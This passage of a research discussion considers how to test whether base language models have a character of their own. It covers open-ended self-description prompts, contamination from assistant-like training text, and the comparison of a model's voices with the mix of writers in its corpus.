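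Open-ended completions such as "I would describe myself as" suit base models better. If a base model trained on assistant text usually completed this sentence in the voice of a polite, methodical assistant, the voice would most likely be skew inherited from that text. Ordinary web text could have the same effect, since Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current ones.

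Arcee's Trinity checkpoints would help to locate such a voice, and Krishna and colleagues recommend Trinity-Large-TrueBase for future work. A voice already present in TrueBase would still not be clear evidence of character, because that checkpoint was probably trained on some assistant-like text too. A model trained only on older text would avoid this problem, and at least one exists whose training data includes nothing written after 1930.

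Even in that model, a default voice would not be enough to show a character of its own. When a prompt contains no information about the writer, a good predictor should reproduce the mix of writers in its corpus, and one kind of writer may dominate that mix. Researchers would have to show that the model's voices were less varied than those in the corpus, or different in kind, and that the difference remained when the prompt was clearly written as someone else.
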